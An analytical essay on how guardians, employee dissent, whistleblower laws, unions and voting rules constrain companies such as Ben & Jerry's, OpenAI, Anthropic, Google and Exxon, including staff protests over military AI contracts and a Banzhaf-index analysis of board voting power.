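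In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

Van den Hoek concluded in spring 2025 that the independent board was "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission and far more effective than contractual promises. Within a year, all its independent directors were gone. Still, a board whose directors chose their own successors had lasted 25 years under an owner with different priorities.

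### What the board cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever's value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

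Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott. Unilever published disappointing results the same week as the announcement, and rising commodity prices were reducing its expected profit margins. Early in 2022, its failed bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business upset investors, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz was buying Unilever shares. When the chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire, a Reuters headline mentioned the GSK bid and the activist but not Ben & Jerry's.

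The pension funds sold almost $1 billion of shares, according to Gioino. This was less than 1% of Unilever's market value, and other investors bought the shares. The change in Unilever's share price between the announcement on 19 July and the results on 22 July, adjusted for market movements, would give a better estimate of the damage, but Fried and Reiter don't provide it.

The board's decision brought Unilever lawsuits, bad publicity and a costly settlement, and may have contributed to the spin-off. But Unilever spun off its whole ice cream business, including Magnum, which outsells Ben & Jerry's, and described the move as an attempt to regain shareholders' confidence.

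### Did the guardians defeat their own missions?

Zinger went from a Ben & Jerry's licensee whose contract was about to expire to the permanent owner of a local brand. This is Fried and Reiter's best evidence that guardians can bring about the opposite of what they want. The defeat was not complete, since Zinger did not get the English-language trademarks and the directors won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers.

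Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was never part of the mission. They say the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and food ingredients, and that its charter called the mission nonpartisan. But in the mission statement that van den Hoek reproduces, the company also aimed to "eliminate injustices" internationally and to support nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice. Unilever at first acknowledged the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. If the boycott fell outside the mission, the case is weaker evidence about guardians who stay within their powers.

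Their reading of OpenAI is more doubtful. They think the board dismissed Altman at least partly over safety and may have made the company less safe, because he returned while cautious directors and researchers left. The law firm that investigated the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust instead. Altman would have stayed if the board had done nothing, so the dismissal did not cause him to remain in charge. It did cause the directors to leave, but the researchers left months later and might have gone anyway. Investors were in real danger of losing money for a few days, yet within three months they were buying shares from employees at the $80 billion valuation.

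Nobody can observe what would have happened at either company without guardians. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis. But such directors might have closed the Vermont factory.

Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, and their two crises occurred over about 35 combined years of operation under these arrangements. Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he did not name the dispute or the side that hired him. This is a reason for caution about the paper's harsher judgments of the people involved, though the main events at Ben & Jerry's are well documented regardless.

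The same two cases also support the opposite criticism. The guardians lost at Ben & Jerry's because Unilever controlled the business, and at OpenAI because the staff could leave. Guardians with broad formal authority but little control over people or assets may do little for years and then attempt something they can't carry out.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Self-appointed guardians also control some very successful companies. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school. A foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

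| Company | Guardian | What the guardian must pursue | Can investors dismiss the guardian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | Independent directors | The social mission and the brand's integrity | No |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | AI that benefits all of humanity | No |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Responsible AI development for humanity's long-term good | Yes, with a large enough majority |
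| Hershey | Milton Hershey School Trust | Income for a school and its pupils | No |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | A stable company, medical research and humanitarian work | No |

Hershey's trustees would breach their duty if they let the company sacrifice profit, because the school needs the money. Novo Nordisk's foundation also relies on the company's profits to pay for research and humanitarian work. At both companies, higher profits usually mean more money for the mission, so the guardians rarely have to choose between profit and mission. Fried and Reiter conclude that neither example should reassure investors in OpenAI, whose guardians may have to block a profitable product because it is dangerous.

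Like the other two, though, the OpenAI Foundation owns part of its company and gives money to charity. If it still holds 26% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, a 1% rise in the company's value adds more than $3 billion to what it can eventually give away. Fried and Reiter accept that this may make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit. Anthropic's trustees have no such incentive, because their trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits.

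### What a removal clause gives up

A removal clause like Anthropic's works mainly as a threat. Guardians who want to keep their positions will avoid decisions that would unite investors against them. Investors also have a reason for restraint, because dismissing guardians during a real emergency could provoke public anger or government intervention. Fried and Reiter therefore expect investors to use the clause only against guardians widely seen as unreasonable. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested.

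Fried and Reiter admit that the clause also makes guardians more likely to do too little. It probably weakens protection most when a danger is not yet public. Suppose confidential tests persuade the guardians to seek a six-month delay to a model. Investors can see the lost revenue, while the public knows nothing of the tests and would hardly object if the guardians were replaced. The guardians would then have a strong reason to give way. A right to publish their reasons would strengthen their position.

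The threat at Anthropic has also changed since Fried and Reiter wrote their paper. The company's outside investors probably can't use the clause without the founders' support, so the trustees now have more reason to worry about upsetting the founders than about the stock market's reaction.

### Would rivals take what a guarded company gives up?

Fried and Reiter think guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because rivals without guardians would rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies gave up. Engineers could also take an abandoned project to another company or start their own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that employees and investors who don't believe the warnings about AI can choose a less careful developer.

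This argument applies much better to products than to accidents. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance each year of causing a serious accident during internal testing. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If guardians at one company eliminate its risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The other four gain no opportunity from that company's better monitoring, so they have no reason to offset the improvement.

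If the danger comes from releasing a product that rivals can also build, a company whose board guards its mission may only delay that danger. The delay can still be useful if others prepare, and Anthropic's handling of its model Mythos shows that one developer can give them time to do so. Anthropic held back general access to the model, which could help attackers break into computer systems. According to Just Security, it gave access to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. Unauthorised users later reportedly gained access to the model. The decision to restrict access was the company's, and nothing shows that its trustees were behind it.

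The time gained depends on how far behind the rivals are, and competition can also make a careful company less willing to hold back. Anthropic used to pause development of a model that might be dangerous. In February 2026, it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fried and Reiter.

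## When does employee dissent change a decision?

In 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon AI contract. In 2026 hundreds of them tried to stop a much larger one, but Google signed it anyway. Employees, unlike advisers and small shareholders, can stop doing the work. But managers will act on that threat only if they believe it and would lose more by ignoring it than by giving in.

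### What employees can threaten

An employee's threat to quit is strongest when their skills are rare. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign inside Google's AI laboratory against the 2026 contract. Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten people who were hard to replace, or even one, might be enough.

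One employee whose departure would be very costly can have more influence on a decision than a hundred who are easier to replace. Suppose giving up a contract would cost a company $200 million. If a hundred engineers each have a 20% chance of leaving if the company keeps it, and each would cost $1 million to replace, the company expects to lose $20 million and keeps the contract. If instead one leading scientist has a 50% chance of leaving, which would set back the next model at a cost of $600 million, the expected loss is $300 million and the company should give up the contract.

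Employees can also threaten to leave together, as almost all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but such a threat is hard to sustain. Suppose ten senior researchers would each resign only if at least seven of the others did too. If the company persuades three to stay, each of the remaining seven can count on only six others, so nobody leaves. Turner expected Google to try this tactic, perhaps with retention bonuses of $15 million.

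Employees know things that outsiders don't and can report them to a director, a regulator or a reporter. A respected researcher who quits publicly can also make it harder for the company to recruit people who believe in its mission.

Employees have limited power to resign, speak out or protest. Staff at AI developers often hold unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay, so resigning can cost them a lot of money. Most have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies can also dismiss protesters. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud and AI contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government.

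Anonymity protects employees from dismissal but weakens the threat their dissent poses. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter warning about the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Amazon's managers couldn't tell from the letter whether anyone they badly needed had signed.

As AI systems take over more of the coding and experiments, a company can more easily carry on without its ordinary engineers, so they may lose influence and the few people who decide what to build may gain it.

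### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and analyse objects in drone videos. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", as quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook.

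Management first offered a set of ethical principles. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting in April that the company was drafting them. About a dozen employees resigned in protest the following month. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they had become "less and less impressed" with the company's response to people's concerns.

Google then decided not to renew the contract, which ended in March 2019. In June 2018 it published principles that ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. That October it withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying the work might conflict with the principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

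The protest did not end Maven. Palantir took over the work, and Maven became a core military system. Google also lost little money by giving up the work, since The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the value of the original contract at a few million dollars.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. In December 2022 Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter arguing that military work broke the principles. They asked Google to end military access to their technology and create an internal body to prevent such access in future. Three months later they had received no meaningful reply, according to a *Time* investigation summarised in البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024).

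On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes their replacement as vague language that could allow both. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed and that Google still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objected that unless a principle settles some questions in advance, people can talk themselves out of it later.

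### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused, although he expected to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

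Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel them. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from their promise not to disparage OpenAI, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has brought the terms back.

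OpenAI gave way quickly even though there was no petition and only a few people had spoken out. It had almost nothing to lose by dropping the terms, and keeping them would have worried any recruit who expected to be paid in shares. Anyone who left later could also check whether OpenAI had kept its word.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other routes fail. Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signers called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The signers could reply that confidentiality agreements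 kept them from giving more.

OpenAI said it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. No major developer adopted all four principles. California later required the largest developers to have anonymous reporting channels, but its legislators were already working on AI safety bills when the letter appeared, so we can't credit the letter with the law.

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left during the same year. Jan Leike, who had led the team that was promised a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left by August. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike's criticism. The departures may have hastened the decision, though OpenAI was also starting to train a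 new model and answering critics elsewhere. But OpenAI never rebuilt Leike's team, and in October it disbanded another that had studied how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI.

*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who appealed to California's attorney general in April 2025, warning that OpenAI's planned restructuring threatened its nonprofit mission. Twelve days after that report, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Two attorneys general had already been questioning the company, so the letter was at most one cause of that decision. Still, the signers had taken their objection to an official who could block the plan.

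### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2024, a group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) began demanding that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. By then, the company had fired several protesters.

In August *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four more employees. On 25 September it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

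Smith told staff that the company's review supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account and that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the newspaper but didn't thank the protesters. Microsoft doesn't look at what customers store, so the newspaper supplied evidence that the company lacked. But the protests kept the subject in the news, and later shareholder proposals on human rights suggest that investors had noticed.

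The protesters got much less than they asked for. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and *The Guardian* reported that the intelligence unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft is not known to have restored the services since.

### The military contracts of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Employees at Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter urging their own companies to refuse the same demands. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported about 225 signers at first, and Fortune (2026) later reported nearly 900.

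OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees objected, and customers switched to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which reached the top of Apple's app chart. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the renegotiated terms ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through location records and other data bought from companies. Military intelligence agencies would need a separate change to the contract to use OpenAI's models.

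Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a significant improvement on the surveillance issue but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned because she thought the company had announced the deal before properly defining its limits. OpenAI replied that its red lines were clear (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). The backlash improved the contract, but we can't separate the influence of staff from that of customers.

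At Google, Turner focused on chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doesn't believe Dean threatened to resign.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that set out contract terms and a seven-member review body. The chief scientist would appoint the body, which could delay a contract by up to ten days. Managers could overrule it but would have to disclose this to Google's AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their subordinates liked it but warned that an answer would take months.

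On 27 April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't enforce any limits on how the Pentagon used its models, because it couldn't see what happened on networks cut off from the internet. News that Google had signed a deal for such work came out the same day.

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that it restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Turner argues that these restrictions are not binding because they are worded only as things the Pentagon "should not" do. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* adds that Google has no right to veto how the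 government uses the models.

Google had much more to lose in 2026 than in 2018. The contract was worth $200 million, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, and the Pentagon had asked for tens of billions of dollars for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had also just shown what it might do to a company that refused. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed terms but thinks Google could then have walked away.

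Several people resigned afterwards, but none of the departures is known to have changed the contract. Turner left in June. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, wrote that management had "lost its moral compass", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Dean left in August, though no public information connects this to the contract. In October the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori quit, and Liguori spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. Google said that it reviews such contracts consistently and bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

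The older protest still had some effect. According to *New York Times* reporting quoted by Turner, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Maven in 2018 and they worried it might back out again. A successful protest can therefore make a company a less attractive supplier for years, which also gives its managers a reason to show that they no longer give in to protests.

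### Which concessions lasted

| Dispute | Who took part | Management's answer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers, a dozen resignations | Let the contract end and pledged not to build AI weapons | Contract not resumed; pledge dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | A few former employees and a reporter | Withdrew the terms within a week | No known return |
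| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | 13 signers | Pointed to an existing hotline | California requires some of what it asked for |
| Google DeepMind's military work, 2024 | About 200 signers | No meaningful reply after three months | Google has since taken on classified work |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2024–25 | Petitions, a camp and a sit-in | Dismissed protesters, then cut some services to one unit | No known return; other contracts kept |
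| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | About 100 signers of the joint letter, at least one resignation | Tightened the terms on surveillance | Contract kept |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | More than 580 signers, at least four resignations | Signed the contract | Contract kept |

How much a company had to give up explains these results better than the number of signers does. Google in 2018, OpenAI in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025 each gave up something small compared with their whole business. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms after a handful of people spoke out, while hundreds of signatures failed to stop Google's contract in 2026.

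Concessions seem to last when the company continues to give up little by keeping them. Google's decision about Maven applied to one contract, and Google had little to take back once Palantir had the work. The weapons pledge applied to every future contract, so keeping it meant giving up more potential revenue as the military market grew. Google also needed nobody's consent to drop the pledge, and the people who had won it had no enforceable agreement. OpenAI's exit terms would be harder to bring back, because each departing employee would see them and could now expect support from reporters and legislators.

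Seven disputes are too few to prove a rule, and the latest concessions have had little time to fail.

### Disputes the public never hears about

These disputes are also unrepresentative, because the public hears about dissent mainly when managers have rejected it. An engineer who persuades a manager to run another month of tests has no reason to call a reporter. Dissent may have succeeded in this way at Google in 2026, when the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for controlling drone swarms. BGR, citing Bloomberg, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, but Google's official reason was a lack of resources. The public also misses many failures, such as concerns that employees raise once and then drop.

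*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) analysed more than 1.2 million reports that employees of listed US companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that many complaints are useful to managers and that a company with few complaints isn't necessarily safer.

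Employees who take their concerns outside the company often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important duties. Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers could often claim part of what the government recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

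Staff who oppose a lawful decision have to persuade the company, because they can't ask the authorities to act as a whistleblower reporting fraud can. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford's *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008) studied one such campaign, for same-sex partner health benefits at the largest US companies from 1990 to 2005. The benefits spread more widely once companies known for resisting activists had adopted them, while adoption by companies known for giving in had little influence. A safety rule won by staff at Anthropic might therefore influence other developers less than the same rule at Meta. But partner benefits were cheap and helped companies recruit, so the finding may not extend to demands such as refusing a large contract, which has neither advantage.

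### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the EU's whistleblower directive and a bill before the US Congress deal with part of this problem.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53 | Most other staff, contractors, reports to the press |
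| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Dangers that break none of these laws; military AI |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in Congress | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with specific dangers | Not yet law; reports to the press |

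SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing covered employees for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company who can investigate. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct but doesn't cover every danger.

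The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform their directors of reports at least once a quarter. This could help a safety committee that depends on managers for information. But a quarterly summary could easily have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which came less than a month after the first warning signs.

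The EU directive covers more people. It lets them go public if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, usually within three months. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but British law protects workers who report crimes or dangers to health and safety.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in November. A separate House draft from June combines whistleblower protection with a three-year override of state rules on AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes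 Aim At AI*. Depending on the override's wording, employees could gain federal rights but lose some of their rights under California law.

These measures would have done little to protect the people who protested against military contracts, because they cover employees who report a danger or a violation of the law, not those who think a lawful contract is wrong. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

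### A right to refuse the work

Google DeepMind's London staff are seeking a contract that would give them what whistleblower laws don't. In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a bid for recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands, which include the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

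Talks with Google DeepMind failed, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, for a ballot. John Chadfield, a union official, accused management of treating the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that by 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 people.

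Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over Google's customers. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A right to refuse certain tasks is closer to a working condition than a ban on military contracts is, so it may be the most realistic of the three demands. Some staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's main AI model, Gemini. Liguori, who helped organise the campaign before resigning, now thinks petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

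If employees had a right to refuse tasks, Google could give the work they refused to somebody else. This would be easy for most tasks, but if only a few people knew how to do the work and some of them refused, the project would slow down without anyone having to resign.

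## Under what conditions does a minority gain real control?

A vote gives its holder power over a decision only if it can change the result. A member whose vote would turn a losing side into a winning one is "pivotal". A shareholder with 5% may be pivotal at one company and irrelevant at another, depending on who owns the other 95%.

### How to measure voting power

The usual measure of a member's voting power is the Banzhaf index. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in 1965, though Lionel Penrose had invented it in 1946. In a body of *n* members, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of the other members voting in favour. A member's index is the fraction of these combinations that lose without that member's vote and win with it.

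*Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance* (Leech, 2001) gives the example of a company whose three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2%. Any two of them make a majority, so each is pivotal in two of the four ways the other two can vote and has a voting power index of one half. The holder of 2% therefore has as much voting power as a holder of 49%.

Suppose one shareholder has 50.1% and a thousand others own the rest. The large holder can win any vote alone, and the others together reach only 49.9%, so none of them is ever pivotal. The large holder's index is 1 and everyone else's is 0. An investor who raised a stake from 1% to 40% would still have no voting power. If Anthropic's co-founders vote together, they are in the large holder's position on general matters.

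A shareholder can dominate with much less than half of the shares if the rest are widely spread. Leech considers a company with one holder of 30% and seventy holders of 1% each. If each small holder votes at random, the large holder decides the outcome more than 99.9% of the time, and any given small holder decides it about once in 7,300 votes.

Blocs have the same effect on a board. If a decision needs four votes out of seven and four directors always vote together, those four decide everything until one of them defects.

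| How the seven directors vote | Power of the original bloc | Power of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Four together, three separately | 100% | 0% each |
| Three together, four separately | 87.5% | 12.5% each |
| Three together, another three together, one alone | 50% | 50% for the other bloc, 50% for the director alone |

After the defection, each of the three directors who previously had no power casts the deciding vote in one case out of eight. If those three also vote as a bloc, the defector has as much power as either bloc. Anthropic's seventh director could hold a similar position between the directors chosen by its trust and those chosen by its founders.

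The index measures what the voting rules allow, and it can be a poor guide to what will happen. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although directors who share an employer or a worldview tend to agree. Leech accepts that the method doesn't apply to an issue on which members' preferences are already known.

### How a supermajority rule creates a veto

If a decision needs *q* votes out of *n*, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. On a board of seven, blocking takes four members under a simple majority, three if a decision needs five votes, and two if it needs six.

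*Don't Be a Dummy* (2010) gives the example of a company whose shareholders hold 51%, 20%, 19% and 10%. Under simple majority, the largest shareholder has all the power. If decisions need 75%, the largest can still block anything but can no longer pass anything alone. It then has 40% of the swings (cases where a winning coalition would lose without a given shareholder), and the others have 20% each, even though one owns twice as much as another. Any two of the three smaller shareholders can block a decision together, but none can do so alone.

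The sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to block a decision from the power to bring one about. On a seven-member board that decides by simple majority, each director could, by changing their vote, defeat 31% of the winning combinations of votes and turn 31% of the losing ones into winning ones. If the rule requires five votes, those figures become 52% and 15%.

A supermajority rule helps a cautious minority only if the company needs the board's approval to go ahead. If a release needs five of the board's seven votes, three worried directors can stop it. But if managers may release a model unless five directors object, three directors who want the release can keep the board from stopping it.

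### Three seats at ExxonMobil

In December 2020 a new investment fund called Engine No. 1 began a campaign for seats on the board of the oil company Exxon. The fund owned 0.02% of the shares. It argued that Exxon had performed badly, was adapting too slowly to the shift away from fossil fuels and had too few directors with experience in energy. It nominated four candidates for the 12 seats instead of filing an advisory proposal. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of them.

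Engine No. 1 had almost no voting power of its own. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fund's third successful candidate, Alexander Karsner, beat the best-placed loser by 72.7 million votes. That margin was more than 80 times the fund's own stake of roughly 850,000 shares. BlackRock held about 283 million shares and voted for all three successful candidates. Karsner would have lost if BlackRock had withheld its votes from him.

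The three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together held more than 21% of Exxon, according to The National, and each backed at least two of Engine No. 1's candidates. Their support was pivotal, but they had not nominated anyone themselves. Engine No. 1 proposed qualified candidates and made a case that a cautious fund manager could accept. ISS, a firm that advises investors on voting, thought Engine No. 1's main argument was really about Exxon's business performance. BlackRock said it voted as it did partly out of concern about Exxon's long-term financial results.

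Exxon's shareholders still generally supported its management. They re-elected the chief executive, Darren Woods, with 94.1% of the vote, and Hart Energy reported that support for separating the roles of chief executive and chair fell from 32.7% to 22.1%.

Whether the new directors changed Exxon depends on how one measures change. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of climate-minded investors, thinks they had a material effect, according to Sustainable Investor. He pointed out that Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for cutting emissions. After the vote it set several, including net-zero emissions by 2030 from some of its own operations in the Permian Basin, a large oilfield. In January 2026, Exxon reported that it had already met its 2030 plans for reducing greenhouse gas intensity, its operational emissions per unit of output.

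But Exxon also produced much more oil. NYU Stern's *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) reported that the three directors went along with the $60 billion purchase of a rival, Pioneer, and that Exxon's Permian output had risen from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million. In December 2026 Exxon forecast 2 million barrels a day for 2027. Most of the resulting emissions come from customers burning the fuel, and the company's targets don't cover those emissions. Sharfman's *The Illusion of Success* (2022) had already concluded that the campaign accomplished nothing real, partly because Engine No. 1 never gave Exxon specific recommendations for moving into clean energy.

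Sharfman's verdict seems too harsh about targets and disclosure, but the new directors did not stop Exxon from expanding its main business, and they could not have done so alone. A bloc of three would decide 66% of votes if the other nine directors voted at random, but none if the nine agreed. It is also unclear whether the three wanted to stop the expansion, since a spokesman for Engine No. 1 defended the Pioneer purchase. High oil prices made their colleagues even harder to persuade.

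### What reserved seats have achieved

German law gives workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses a company's top managers. Until August 1994, workers held a third of the seats at most stock corporations. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. Generous employers might be more willing to have worker directors, but this does not bias the comparison because the founding date decided which companies had them.

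They found no effect on wages, on the gap between high and low earners, or on workers' share of income. If anything, investment rose, although some economists had predicted it would fall. Christine Blandhol and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pay in Norway in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020). Companies with worker directors paid more, but this was because they were larger and more unionised.

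A third of the votes gives workers no control if the shareholders' directors vote together. At German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers have half the seats, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. In the coal and steel industries, the board has equal numbers from each side plus a neutral member. Those are the only industries where workers can win a vote without persuading any of the shareholders' directors.

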